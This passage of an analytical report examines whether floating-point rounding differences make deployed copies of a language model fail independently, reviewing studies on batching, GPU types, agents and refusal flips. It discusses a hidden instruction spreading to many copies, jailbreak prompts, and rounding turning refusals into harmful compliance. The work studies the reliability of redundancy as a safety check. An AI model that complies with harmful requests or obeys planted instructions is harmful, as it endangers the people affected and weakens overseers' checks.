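In most kernels, the shape of a batch fixes the order of addition. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* therefore describes the perturbation as "a small set of arithmetic paths" rather than as noise. A path is one complete order of operations and roundings, and the path and the prompt together determine a copy's logits.

Many different settings can lead to the same path. Cooper and colleagues tried 72 versions of a matrix-multiplication kernel, combining 18 tile layouts with four ways of splitting the sums. On a single GPU, the 72 versions produced four distinct outputs, because most settings changed the schedule of the work but not the order of addition. These kernels controlled that order unusually tightly, so ordinary ones probably have more paths. In the test with ordinary kernels, eleven of twelve batch sizes gave different bits from a row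 computed alone, but some of those eleven results may have matched one another.

Server software reduces the number of paths further. Zhao and colleagues explain that server programs save time by recording the GPU's operations for a few batch sizes in advance and replaying a recording at each decode step. If a batch falls between two recorded sizes, the program adds dummy tokens to reach the larger one, so two servers with 27 and 31 active requests may both run a batch of 32.

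Some hardware may do the arithmetic the same way however requests are batched. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, batching that changed the output on an NVIDIA L4 left every bit unchanged on an Apple computer, and an older NVIDIA GPU, the T4, was also batch-invariant. On such machines, changes in load would not make copies differ.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 copies that between them use four paths, and that on a borderline prompt each path independently has an even chance of leading to harm. On one in 16 such prompts, all four paths lead to harm, so all 10,000 copies do harm. If each copy rounded independently, the chance of this would be practically zero. Once every path is in use, adding copies doesn't make it less likely that they all do harm.

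Copies are also dependent if they tend to follow the same path at the same time. Let q be the chance that two copies follow the same path from start to finish, and suppose for simplicity that they are independent when they don't. The chance that both do harm on input x is then

q · p(x) + (1 − q) · p(x)²

When q = 0, this is p(x)², as the correlation formula assumes. When q = 1, it is p(x), so the second copy always does what the first does, even on a borderline prompt. The value of q depends on where and when the copies run.

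### Identical prompts in one batch

Suppose a company asks five copies to grade the same answer and takes a majority vote. If the five requests reach one server together, they may share a batch. If they do, and the kernels are position-invariant, meaning that F_n(PX) = P·F_n(X), all five get identical numbers. Let P swap two rows that hold the same prompt. The swap leaves the batch unchanged, so the results are unchanged. But by position invariance, the two rows' results also trade places, so they must be equal. The copies then choose the same token, which keeps their rows identical at the next step. The same argument applies at every step until the answer ends, so the vote is unanimous and q is 1.

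A few kernels lack position invariance. Thinking Machines Lab gives the example of stream-k, a method of dividing a matrix multiplication evenly among cores. If the output has five tiles and the GPU has four cores, each core gets one and a quarter tiles of work. The first core computes tile 1 and the first quarter of each sum in tile 2. The second core computes the rest of tile 2 and the first half of tile 3, and so on. The sums in tiles 2, 3 and 4 are split at one quarter, one half and three quarters, while those in tiles 1 and 5 stay whole. Two identical prompts can get different bits if their rows fall in different tiles. But a tile can cover 128 rows, and each request has only one row during decode, so all the copies in a moderate batch may get the same splits.

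Another exception, ring all-reduce, affects models that need several GPUs per copy. It adds the GPUs' partial results by passing them around a ring. Different parts of the data start at different GPUs, so one part may be summed in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and another in the order 2, 3, 4, 1. According to Gond and colleagues, the order for a token therefore depends on its position in the batch, though newer methods avoid this. Split-KV attention can also treat rows differently, and in a mixture of experts where each expert has limited places, identical prompts compete for them.

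The copies also need to start under the same conditions. If one request arrives slightly early, the server may process its prompt alone and the other four together, so the copies begin with different rounding errors.

The full results of Verma's initial test of Qwen3-8B, with answers of up to 256 tokens, were:

| Context | Compared with the prompt run alone |
|---|---|
| 8 identical prompts | different from token 58 |
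| 32 identical prompts | same |
| 128 identical prompts | same |
| One of 128 mixed prompts | same |

Verma's test covered five contexts, including the lone run. Verma compared each batch with the lone run but did not report whether the eight answers in the smallest batch matched one another. If the kernels were position-invariant and the requests started together, all eight answers switched to the new text at token 58, and a vote among them would have been unanimous. Verma counted two distinct texts in the whole test, which is consistent with all eight switching but also with only some of them switching. One prompt is not enough to estimate how often sharing a batch changes an answer.

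The thousand answers about Richard Feynman show that copies given the same prompt can diverge. The answers fell into 80 groups of identical texts, averaging 12.5 answers each. Such groups could have come from copies that shared a path throughout, or from seven near-ties that were resolved independently in each copy, since seven two-way choices allow 128 different texts. Similarly, the eight copies that wrote "New York City" could have done so independently or because they were rows of the same batch. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to record which answers shared a batch at each step.

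### The same hardware under different load

Copies on different servers are more likely to be independent, because each server's batch can change at every token. With four possible paths at each token, a 100-token answer has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences of paths, so q is probably close to zero for long answers on busy servers.

However, different histories often lead to the same text. Gond and colleagues generated answers with Llama-3.1-8B in ordinary changing batches, then checked the tokens by recomputing them in batches of a fixed shape. In tests of 4,096 requests each, the check found mismatches 96 times on ordinary conversations and 3,351 times on long scientific papers. It found none in about a million tokens on synthetic prompts of 512 tokens with 256-token answers. The method replaced the cached keys and values after each check, so ordinary copies, whose errors stay in the cache,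 would probably diverge more often. Even so, the wide range suggests that varying load makes copies produce different text on some kinds of prompt and hardly ever on others.

Cooper and colleagues repeated bf16 runs on one type of GPU and found exactly the same gap between the top two logits at 95% to 99% of the steps they compared. The batches in those runs differed only because of scheduling, so a live service with changing traffic may produce more variety.

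A mass launch of copies could reduce that variety. Zhao and colleagues note that large offline jobs usually keep a server close to its maximum number of requests. If a company starts thousands of copies at once, many servers may run full batches of the same shape, and their copies would follow the same path much of the time.

Shared prefix caches can make copies more or less alike. Copies that reuse the same stored keys and values for a common system prompt have the same rounding errors in that part. A copy on a server that has deleted those keys and values must recompute them, perhaps in a different batch shape, so its rounding errors may differ.

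In Verma's tests on math problems with a long shared beginning, turning on prefix caching changed 51.5% of Qwen3-8B's answers within 128 tokens, 41.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's and 30.0% of Mistral-7B's. So copies on different servers can give different answers because their caches differ, while copies that reuse the same cache entry lose one source of difference. LMSYS, the organization behind SGLang, tests for this effect separately. Its *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a check that takes beginnings of different lengths from one long text, batches them at random and counts the distinct outputs.

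### Different hardware

Running copies on different types of GPU makes their outputs differ more reliably than running them under different loads. Cooper and colleagues ran Qwen3-4B and an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on the 2024 AIME problems. For both models, repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical text, but every problem gave different text on at least one pair of GPU types. The repeats probably matched because all 30 problems fit into a single batch of 32, so every run had the same conditions. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because a third model, Llama 3.2 3B, differed in 17.8% of the repeats.

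Across the bf16 tests, changing the GPU type typically changed the logit gap by 0.063, and about 1% of steps had a gap below 0.1. When two GPU types produced different texts, the first difference came after 65 to 208 tokens on average, depending on the model and the problem set.

But hardware divides copies into groups, and the copies within a group can still share their errors. In the same study, Cooper and colleagues fixed the order of addition in the matrix multiplications, which stopped load from affecting the output. For Qwen3-4B on grade-school math, one token out of 381,426 still depended on the GPU type. On the H100, the two leading logits were exactly equal, and the decoder broke the tie by choosing the token with the lower number in the vocabulary. On the A100 and L40S, the other token's logit was higher by about four millionths. Under that setup, every H100 copy would choose the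 first token, and every A100 or L40S copy would choose the second. The final answer to the problem was the same on all three GPU types.

Suppose a provider runs 60% of its copies on one kind of chip, 30% on another and 10% on a third. Two randomly chosen copies have a 46% chance (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) of using the same kind. Any difference in rounding between those two copies must then come from load or software. Software can also divide copies into groups that round differently. When Verma switched between two attention kernels, 39.1% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers and 43.0% of Mistral-7B's changed.

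Anthropic is a public example of a mixed fleet, since it uses three kinds of chip. In its 2025 report on a series of faults, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic states that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Neither this promise nor the company's equivalence standards rule out small numerical differences between copies.

However, a copy's requests don't necessarily go to randomly chosen chips. According to Lockwood, who keeps notes on Anthropic's systems, the company ties each session to particular servers so that it can reuse cached text, and it reserves pools of GPUs for long contexts. If so, repeated requests within a session would often run on the same hardware. Agents on long tasks may also share a pool, in which case their hardware would vary less than hardware across the whole fleet.

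### Which situation a simultaneous failure would resemble

A hidden instruction in a widely circulated document would reach copies on many servers over hours or days. Even with the same prompt, the copies would run in different batches, and some would run on different chips. A failure across a whole fleet would therefore mostly resemble the case of the same hardware under different load. Premise 4 is most plausible in this case, though the small number of paths still limits it.

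A failure within a small team of copies would be more like the case of identical prompts in one batch. Companies often start such copies together, for example to vote on an answer or to check one another's work. Companies rely most on the independence of these copies, but these copies are also the most likely to share every rounding error. Sending the requests at different times or to different kinds of chip would make shared errors less likely.

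The case for independence is stronger for long outputs. Once two copies choose different tokens, their later near-ties occur at different points and no longer depend on the same rounding errors. An agent that makes a harmful decision after thousands of tokens may do so in a context that no other copy shares. Copies have much less time to diverge before a decision in the first few tokens. The Feynman answers, for example, all began the same way.

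## Whether the variation changes answers and actions or only wording

Even if numerical differences are independent from copy to copy, they offer no protection if they change only a few words. Premise 3 requires them to affect the harmful decision. Researchers have repeated ordinary tasks many times at temperature zero and graded the results, which gives a first idea of how often these differences affect any decision at all.

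### Text, answer and action

Suppose a customer asks for a refund. If two copies of a model both approve it but word their replies differently, only the text differs. If one approves and the other refuses, their answers differ. If both approve but only one calls the tool that pays out the money, their actions differ, and so do the results.

Many differences in text disappear before they reach an action. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent as a loop. In round r the model writes a text Y_r, software turns the text into an action A_r, the outside world returns an observation O_r, and the agent's state S_r, which includes the conversation so far, changes accordingly. Slightly simplified:

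A_r = Parse(Y_r)

O_r = Environment(A_r)

S_{r+1} = Update(S_r, Y_r, A_r, O_r)

Parsing an action from the model's text discards most of the wording, so thousands of different texts can produce the same action. But the text stays in the context, so a phrase that didn't affect this round's action can still change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks in a later round. If the action changes, what the model reads next also changes.

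A single question involves no loop, so two copies differ in substance only if a reader or a program takes different answers from their texts.

### Eight multiple-choice tests, ten times each

Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measured separately how well repeated runs agreed in their text and in their answers. They gave eight multiple-choice tests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral-8x7B and two Llama 3 models, ten times each, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. The tests had 100 to 282 questions each and ranged from following directions to college math. The table shows some of GPT-4o's results for prompts that began with a few solved examples.

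| Test | Same text in all ten runs | Same answer in all ten runs | Right in every run | Right in at least one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 46.0% | 99.6% | 98.4% | 98.8% |
| Humorous edits of names | 0.0% | 95.2% | 88.4% | 93.2% |
| European history | 9.1% | 81.2% | 72.1% | 89.1% |
| Accounting | 4.6% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 89.0% |
| College math | 0.0% | 50.0% | 44.0% | 88.0% |

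In the test on humorous edits, GPT-4o never wrote the same text all ten times, but it almost always chose the same option. In college math its texts varied just as widely, and the answer changed on half of the questions. The share of differing texts is therefore almost useless for predicting the share of differing answers.

On the 100-question college math test, GPT-4o answered 44 questions correctly every time. It gave the same wrong answer every time on 6 and a mixture of wrong answers on another 6. It got the remaining 44 right in some runs and wrong in others.

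Much of this variation doesn't show up in the overall score, because some questions go from right to wrong while others go from wrong to right. Across all models and tests, accuracy differed by up to 15 percentage points between the best and worst of ten runs. The gap between the share of questions a model answered correctly at least once and the share it answered correctly every time was far larger, reaching 72 points for Mixtral on college math.

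But agreement across ten runs is a strict standard. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) gives the example of a system that returns one label with 90% probability and another with 10%. Three independent runs all agree 73% of the time, and eight runs all agree 43% of the time. By the same calculation, ten runs all agree only 35% of the time, although any two of them agree 82% of the time. So GPT-4o's 50% agreement across ten runs on college math does not mean that two copies would disagree on half of the questions.

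Atil and colleagues found that answers agreed less often when the models wrote more. When the prompts included examples, answers also agreed more often on tests where the models scored well. Adding examples to the prompt raised GPT-3.5's agreement on college math answers from 46% to 89%, but lowered Mixtral's on a test about geometric shapes from 90.4% to 12.0%.

The models ran on servers that the researchers did not control, so they could only guess at the cause of the variation. When they ran the smaller Llama model on their own GPUs without the usual speed optimizations, its output did not vary. The program that extracted the answers was also imperfect. In one test without examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 apparently gave the same text on 97.2% of questions but the same answer on only 95.6%, which could not happen if the program always extracted the same answer from the same text.

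### Newer measurements

Those scores belong to models from 2023 and 2024, but later experiments show a similar contrast between short and long answers. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, needed to know how much a model's score changes when its instructions stay the same. They ran small Qwen2.5 models repeatedly on 600 test items per task, and counted the items that were right in one run and wrong in another. For the pair of runs that differed most, under a heavy and varied server load, the shares were:

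| Task | Model size | Items that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting questions into 50 types | 1.5 billion parameters | 0.7% |
| Sorting questions into 50 types | 7 billion | 1.5% |
| Sorting bank customers' requests | 1.5 billion | 1.2% |
| Grade-school math | 1.5 billion | 9.8% |

On the math problems, the model's accuracy ranged only from 61.0% to 64.3% across all runs, a difference of about 20 problems. But between the two most different runs, about 59 answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. At least 20 of those changes must therefore have been in the opposite direction to the change in overall accuracy.

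The disagreement formula from the discussion of independent failures turns these figures into a correlation between copies. With an error rate of about 37% and a disagreement rate of 9.8%, it is

1 − 0.098 / (2 × 0.37 × 0.63) ≈ 0.79

This estimate is low because it uses the two runs that differed most. So even on the task with the most variation, two copies usually failed on the same problems.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated greedy runs on the same wording of a question differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, depending on the model and the test.

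Data processing seems to be even more stable. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) reports that the exact text of outputs differed about 1% to 7% of the time, but a language model judge rated more than 99% of them equivalent. By that judge's standard, nearly all of the variation was in wording.

Other studies report only total scores, so the difference between runs gives only a minimum for the number of changed answers. *MemCode* (2026) describes six runs of a system that answers questions about long conversations, using GPT-4o mini at temperature zero. In each run, the system answered between 1,199 and 1,212 of 1,540 questions correctly. At least 13 answers changed between the best run and the worst, but the number could be several times as high.

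### Reasoning models

Yuan and colleagues tested how the variation affects models that reason at length. They used two reasoning models from DeepSeek, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and two ordinary chat models, limited to 2,048. They ran each model on two sets of math problems and three sets of programming problems under twelve setups, which covered every combination of two GPU types (A100 and L40S), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. The table gives the bf16 results for the AIME'24 competition problems and for MATH500, a set of 500 math problems. The accuracy columns show the standard deviation across the twelve setups, in percentage points.

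| Model | Accuracy on AIME'24 | Accuracy on MATH500 | Answers on MATH500 that differed in text | Typical variation in length on MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 1.04 | 99.6% | 2,774 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 1.59 | 100% | 4,015 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B (chat) | 1.71 | 0.83 | 90.2% | 53 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B (chat) | 1.92 | 0.94 | 77.6% | 124 tokens |

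Higher precision removed nearly all of this variation. For the first model on MATH500, the paper's main text reports that over 90% of answers diverged in bf16 and 2.2% in fp32, but its appendix gives the fp32 figure as 5.8%. On AIME'24, that model's accuracy did not vary in fp32.

The standard deviation of 9.15 points is probably an overestimate. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each answer moves the score by 3.33 points, and 9.15 points is about 2.7 problems. If each problem's outcome varies independently with a probability p of success, it adds p(1 − p) to the variance of the number solved. This is at most 0.25, when p is one half. If the model had an even chance on all 30 problems, the standard deviation would be √7.5, or 2.74 problems, which is 9.13 points. The measured value is about the same, but an even chance on every problem in a competition is hard to believe, and twelve setups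 give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. The other reasoning model's 4.60 points would require an even chance on about eight problems if its outcomes on the rest didn't vary.

On MATH500, which has enough problems for steadier estimates, the reasoning models' scores varied only slightly more than the chat models'. But here too, individual results changed more than the steady scores suggest. By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 1.04 points over 500 problems corresponds to about 108 problems that the model is equally likely to get right or wrong, or to a larger number with more lopsided odds. For the chat model Qwen2.5-7B, a standard deviation of 0.83 points corresponds to about 69 such even-odds problems.

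### Why long reasoning can change the answer

A longer answer has more steps where a token can flip, and Yuan and colleagues found that the two most likely tokens were often nearly tied in reasoning text. But the reasoning models did not always diverge earlier. On AIME'24 in bf16, the twelve setups' outputs first differed after an average of 46 and 67 tokens for the two reasoning models, and 82 and 22 for the two chat models. Llama-3.1-8B diverged soonest, at 22 tokens, but its accuracy varied much less than that of either reasoning model.

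What happens after the first difference matters more. A chat model has a few hundred tokens left and mostly uses them to carry out the method it has already begun. A reasoning model has thousands left, so a different opening phrase may lead it to try another method, make an arithmetic mistake that the other run avoided, or skip a check that would have caught one. The extra length can also help runs agree, because two runs that start with different methods can both reach the correct result. This must have happened often on MATH500, since practically every text diverged while most answers stayed the same.

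Some of the contrast on AIME'24 may simply be due to low accuracy. A chat model that fails nearly all of the problems under every setup has few correct answers to lose, so its score stays stable.

*Training-Free Prompt Selection for Efficient Reinforcement Learning With Partial Rollouts* (2026) reports that greedy decoding drives DeepSeek-R1-Distill, the family both reasoning models belong to, into endless repetition. Accuracy with greedy decoding differed by 12 to 18 points from accuracy with random sampling. Training runs that differed only in their random seed had a spread of 2.7 to 9.6 points with greedy decoding, compared with 0.4 to 1.0 with sampling. A token flip may therefore sometimes decide whether a model gets stuck in a loop rather than which conclusion it reaches. This would fit the response lengths on AIME'24, which typically varied by more than 9,000 tokens for both reasoning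 models.

The twelve setups also do not seem to make a model better or worse at math. Yuan and colleagues repeated the AIME'24 test at a temperature of 0.7 under six setups and averaged many runs per problem. For the model whose standard deviation between setups had been 9.15 points, it fell to 1.72 points with 16 runs per problem and to 0.37 with 64. Rounding influences which runs succeed but has little effect on the average success rate.

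### Agents that fix software

Early differences between runs can also change the information an agent works with. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the effect on SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check each fix. They combined three open models with two scaffolds, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each of the six combinations attempted every problem ten times at temperature zero and ten times at the model's recommended temperature, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

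At temperature zero, the standard deviation of each agent's score was between 1.0 and 1.8 points. The agent with the largest standard deviation solved 19.8% of the problems in its worst run and 25.2% in its best. At the recommended temperatures, the standard deviation was between 0.7 and 1.5 points, and every agent's score varied at least as much at temperature zero as it did at these temperatures.

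These figures allow a rough estimate of the correlation between copies. If p(x) now stands for the chance of solving problem x, m for its average and N for the number of problems, and if problems within a run succeed or fail independently, then the variance of the score is E[p(1 − p)] / N. Substituting this into the correlation formula gives

correlation ≈ 1 − N · Var(score) / (m(1 − m))

Devstral-2, a 123-billion-parameter coding model, solved 35.4% of the problems with the second scaffold, with a standard deviation of 1.7 points:

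1 − 500 × 0.017² / (0.354 × 0.646) ≈ 0.37

The correlation averages about 0.4 over the six combinations at temperature zero. The individual estimates range from below 0.1 to about 0.7 because ten runs are too few for precision. Anything that affected a whole run, such as a server fault, would make the correlation look lower than it is. Still, these agents' outcomes were clearly less alike than the small model's on grade-school math.

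Devstral-2 with this scaffold solved 60.3% of the problems at least once in five attempts at temperature zero. Identical copies would have stayed at 35.4%, and fully independent ones would have reached 89%.

Some of this variation may come from tools rather than rounding, because tools can behave differently from run to run, for instance when a command takes too long. But with the simpler scaffold at temperature zero, two runs typically diverged at token 32 for Qwen3-32B and at token 56 for DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B trained for coding. The model was probably still writing its first message then, before any tool had returned a result. With sampling, runs typically diverged at tokens 9 and 5, respectively.

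Bjarnason and colleagues describe two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django, a framework for building websites. The runs were identical for 93 tokens. Then the first continued with a plan to search for the class, and the second with a plan to check the Django source code. The first run searched a single file whose location it had assumed, while the second searched the whole directory. Both found the right file, but the first inserted the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second, having read more of the surrounding code, completed the task.

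The two plans mean nearly the same thing, so comparing their meanings at token 94 would have shown no difference. This pair of runs does not prove that the token decided the outcome, because the runs could have gone wrong at many later points. A researcher could test whether it did by restarting the agent many times from each version of the sentence and comparing the success rates.

### Different routes to the same decision

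In more restricted tasks, agents often take different steps but reach the same decision. *DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) tested agents on invented cases of suspicious transactions and errors in financial data. The agents could call tools that returned fixed results, and then had to choose one of three decisions, such as dismissing, investigating or escalating an alert.

Gemini 2.0 Flash handled each case three times at temperature zero. On average, 93.7% of its runs gave the most common decision for their case, and 88.7% called tools in the most common order. All three decisions agreed in 81 cases, but the tools or their order differed in 20 of those. Four smaller models, run locally eight times per case, varied much less. Their tools or tool order differed in at most 5.9% of the cases with unanimous decisions.

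Some of these differences are harmless, such as looking up two facts in the opposite order. Others change what the agent does. In one data-error case, Gemini decided to escalate in all three runs but called the tool that alerts a human in only one. In another, a local copy of Qwen 2.5 7B decided in all eight runs to repair an error automatically, but only seven applied the repair, and one stopped after checking that it was valid. Comparing only the final decisions would have shown perfect agreement in both cases.

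The decision can also change even when the tool calls stay the same. In eight runs on a third case, the same Qwen model called the same tools in the same order, but it decided to quarantine the data seven times and to repair it once. In Khatchadourian's other study, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, used the same sequence of tools every time on three transaction alerts but reached different decisions. The software behind these records filled in a default decision whenever it could not read the model's own, so some of the differences may not come from the model.

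Khatchadourian's larger study tested eight configurations, two of which ran Claude models at their default temperature. Across all eight, the agent's route varied in 122 cases where every run reached the same decision. In 17 of these cases only the order of the tools changed, and in 58 only the number of times the agent called them. In the other 47 the set of tools changed, and 36 of those involved a tool that controls or carries out an action. So about three in ten of these differences could have affected what the agent did as well as what it read.

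The gap in consistency between decisions and routes is even wider in newer models. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 repeated the same cases without a temperature setting, so sampling rather than rounding probably caused most of the variation. About 95% and 94% of their runs still gave the most common of the three possible decisions. Only 52% and 45% followed the most common route when the comparison also covered the inputs to each tool.

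### Where temperature zero and real variation meet

Evidence from ordinary tasks suggests that the variation mostly affects only wording when a model classifies, extracts or chooses among a few options after little writing. It changes the answer more often when the model has to work out a hard problem, and it often changes the result when an agent explores and edits software. Length alone does not determine how much the outcome varies. Outcomes vary most on problems near the limit of the model's ability, because it will usually solve easy problems and fail at those beyond its ability whatever steps it takes.

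Variation in short decisions can still add up when a program chains them. Atil and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system with four classifiers in a row, each stable 95% of the time. If the classifiers vary independently, the whole chain is stable only 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of the time.

Premise 3 therefore largely fails for grading, extraction and classification, where temperature zero is still the usual advice but rounding rarely changes the results. It holds for long reasoning and agentic work, which vary much more in substance, but many of the models that companies would choose for this work no longer allow greedy decoding. This limits the protection that variation at temperature zero can provide.

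Rewording a prompt also changes answers more than differences in rounding do. When Faghih and colleagues asked the same question in different words, greedy answers differed in correctness in up to 16.4% of cases, compared with at most 4.9% when they repeated one wording. In a separate test at a temperature of 0.7, two answers from Qwen3-8B to a factual question disagreed 6.6% of the time when the wording was the same and 17.2% of the time when it was different. A company that wants a second opinion from another copy would get a more independent one by rephrasing the question than by repeating it and relying on variation from the server's load.

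## Whether the variation changes refusals and harmful behaviour

Math answers and software fixes depend on many steps, any of which can go wrong, but the response to a harmful request usually depends on one decision, whether to refuse. Refusals tend to begin with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so the first few tokens often determine the outcome, when two copies have had almost no time to diverge. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) uses this pattern to detect a refusal before the model has finished writing it.

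When a model is asked for bomb-making instructions, the first token of a refusal probably also has a much higher logit than any alternative. Rounding should therefore turn refusals into compliance only rarely, and mainly on requests where the first tokens of a refusal and a compliant answer are nearly tied. Two researchers tested this at temperature zero by giving open models the same harmful requests several times and counting label flips, which are changes in an answer's classification, such as from refusal to compliance.

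### Batch size and refusals in small models

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies. The first used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and produced 31,410 scored answers. Kadadekar sent the same prompts in batches of up to 32 and compared the labels given to the answers. The safety prompts included harmful instructions, jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) and questions that invite biased answers. Questions on general knowledge, scientific reasoning and common misconceptions tested capability and served as a control, because batching can change any kind of answer.

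Safety labels flipped in 0.51% of cases and capability labels in 0.14%. In a repeat with 7,257 answers, on prompts selected to show the effect more strongly, the rates were 1.68% and 0.42%. Requests that arrive together do not always share a batch, so Kadadekar also ran a test that explicitly put prompts in the same batch. In that test, 0.80% of safety labels flipped, and the results matched those of the simpler method in 99.4% of cases.

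These rates come from automatic scoring. When Kadadekar read 63 candidate flips, only 17 were real changes in behavior. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as when a model refused both times in different words. Correcting for these errors lowers the estimated rate to about 0.16% of answers, close to the 0.14% for capability prompts, so the scorer may have caused most of the apparent difference between the two kinds of prompt. But Kadadekar was the only reviewer, and another might have counted more or fewer real flips.

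The difference also disappeared in a larger study of 15 models with 127,224 records, where safety labels flipped 0.94 times as often as capability labels. The safety flip rate ranged from 0% in the most stable model to 2.39% in the least stable. The type of safety training did not explain this range, since average rates for the four types differed by only 0.28 percentage points, though 15 models are too few to rule out a modest effect.

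The best predictor of a model's safety flip rate was how often batching changed its text at all, with a correlation of 0.909. A model with more token flips has more chances for one of them to fall on a refusal. In GPT-4o's results on multiple-choice tests, the share of differing texts barely predicted the share of differing answers, but those results compared different tasks for one model, whereas Kadadekar compared different models on the same tasks.

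Of the 240 flips in the larger study, 159 went from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. An audit of the initial study had found the opposite tendency, with 26 changes toward harm and 18 away from it. Rounding can therefore raise or lower a model's overall rate of harm, depending on whether the model refuses or complies with most of its borderline prompts. The larger study used automatic scoring without a similar check by hand, so some of its flips are probably reworded refusals too.

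Kadadekar then varied the content of the other requests in batches of eight and found no overall effect on safety across 14,250 records. This result fits the arithmetic of small dense models, in which other requests normally affect a prompt's rounding only through their number and length. But the study could easily have missed a small effect. It could reliably detect only changes of 4.7 percentage points or more, about 30 times the corrected flip rate, and server records confirmed that the requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases.

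Labels flipped in a few of these tests, and 28 of the 31 flips were toward harm. With so few flips, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 97%. The split could be this lopsided even if rounding has no bias toward harm. If a model refuses most borderline prompts in the comparison run, most of the possible flips are away from refusal. Accidental variation in such a model would still mainly add harmful answers.

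The last study supplies the best evidence that batch-dependent rounding causes the flips. Kadadekar took 55 cases whose score had changed in the initial study and reran them in fp16 on an H100, once with ordinary kernels and once with kernels designed to be batch-invariant. The text changed in 25 cases and the label in 22 with the ordinary kernels, but neither changed in any case with the batch-invariant ones.

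Kadadekar chose 55 cases that had flipped before. Of these, 22 flipped again, 15 in the same direction as before and 7 in the opposite direction, and 33 did not. So even among prompts known to be unstable, the outcome in a given batch often depended on the particular machine and software. All 22 flips were on safety prompts, but because of that selection, they don't show that safety is especially fragile.

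Kadadekar also compares batching with quantization, which stores a model's weights in fewer bits. In related studies on the same software, quantization changed safety behavior much more than batching did. Two copies quantized differently, which are no longer strictly copies, are therefore likely to disagree more often than two exact copies on servers with different loads.

### Five greedy runs of 876 harmful prompts

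Somewhat larger models flipped more often in *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026). Larsen tested four models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful requests from two standard test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each model answered each request five times at each of four temperatures, which gave 70,080 answers in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labeled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows how many of the requests received more than one label in five runs.

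| Model | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Sampling at a temperature of 1 raised the average flip rate from 7.8% to 19.4%. The factor by which the rate increased ranged from about 1.5 for Qwen 3 8B to more than 4.5 for Llama 3.1 8B.

Larsen also compared the texts at temperature zero for two of the models. Llama 3.1 8B gave five byte-identical answers to 73.4% of the requests, while Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 17.6%. Yet Qwen's flip rate was less than twice Llama's. Among the requests whose texts differed, the label changed for about 19% with Llama and 10% with Qwen. Again, most differences in text were only in wording.

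Some of the label flips came from the judge rather than the model under test. The judge sampled at a temperature of 1, so it could give the same text different labels. Larsen found that it did so in 1 of Llama's 643 sets of identical answers and in 9 of Qwen's 154. So at least 9 of Qwen's 81 flips came from the judge alone.

The judge could have caused many more of the flips, because it also read the answers that differed. If it was just as inconsistent on those, it could have caused about 50 of the 81 flips, and Qwen's real flip rate would be between about 3% and 8%. By the same calculation, the judge would account for only one or two of Llama's roughly 45 flips, so Llama's 5.1% flip rate is more trustworthy. Larsen could not run this check on Gemma 3 12B or Qwen 3 8B.

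The choice of judge also affected the numbers. Larsen had Llama 3.1 70B label the same two models' answers, and its labels matched Claude's on 89.1% of them. In the most common disagreement, Llama labelled an answer a refusal and Claude labelled it partial compliance. When Larsen kept only the answers on which both judges agreed, the share of requests with any flip across all temperatures fell from 26.8% to 17.5%. This filtering can remove real variation along with the errors, because judges tend to disagree about borderline answers.

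Larsen attributes the variation at temperature zero to floating-point rounding in batches but did not repeat the runs with batch-invariant kernels. Kadadekar's test on the 55 selected cases makes this explanation plausible.

The two researchers' flip rates differ by a factor of about 30, even for Larsen's more stable models. Part of the gap comes from how they counted. Larsen looked for any disagreement among five runs and used three labels, while Kadadekar compared pairs of conditions and checked candidate flips by hand. Kadadekar's models also ran in fp16, whose rounding steps are an eighth the size of bf16's, while Larsen's list of settings does not include a number format. Larsen's requests also included a large group on which the models' responses were especially unstable.

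### Which requests flip

That group consisted of requests for copyrighted text, such as passages from books. Larsen sorted the requests by keyword and called a request unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers across all four temperatures had the same label.

| Type of request | Number of requests | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| Copyrighted text | 112 | 89.3% |
| Hacking | 118 | 22% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 20% |
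| Self-harm | 15 | 0% |

Larsen suggests that the models have no clear standard for whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, but that safety training gives clear guidance on self-harm. Requests with obvious danger words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others.

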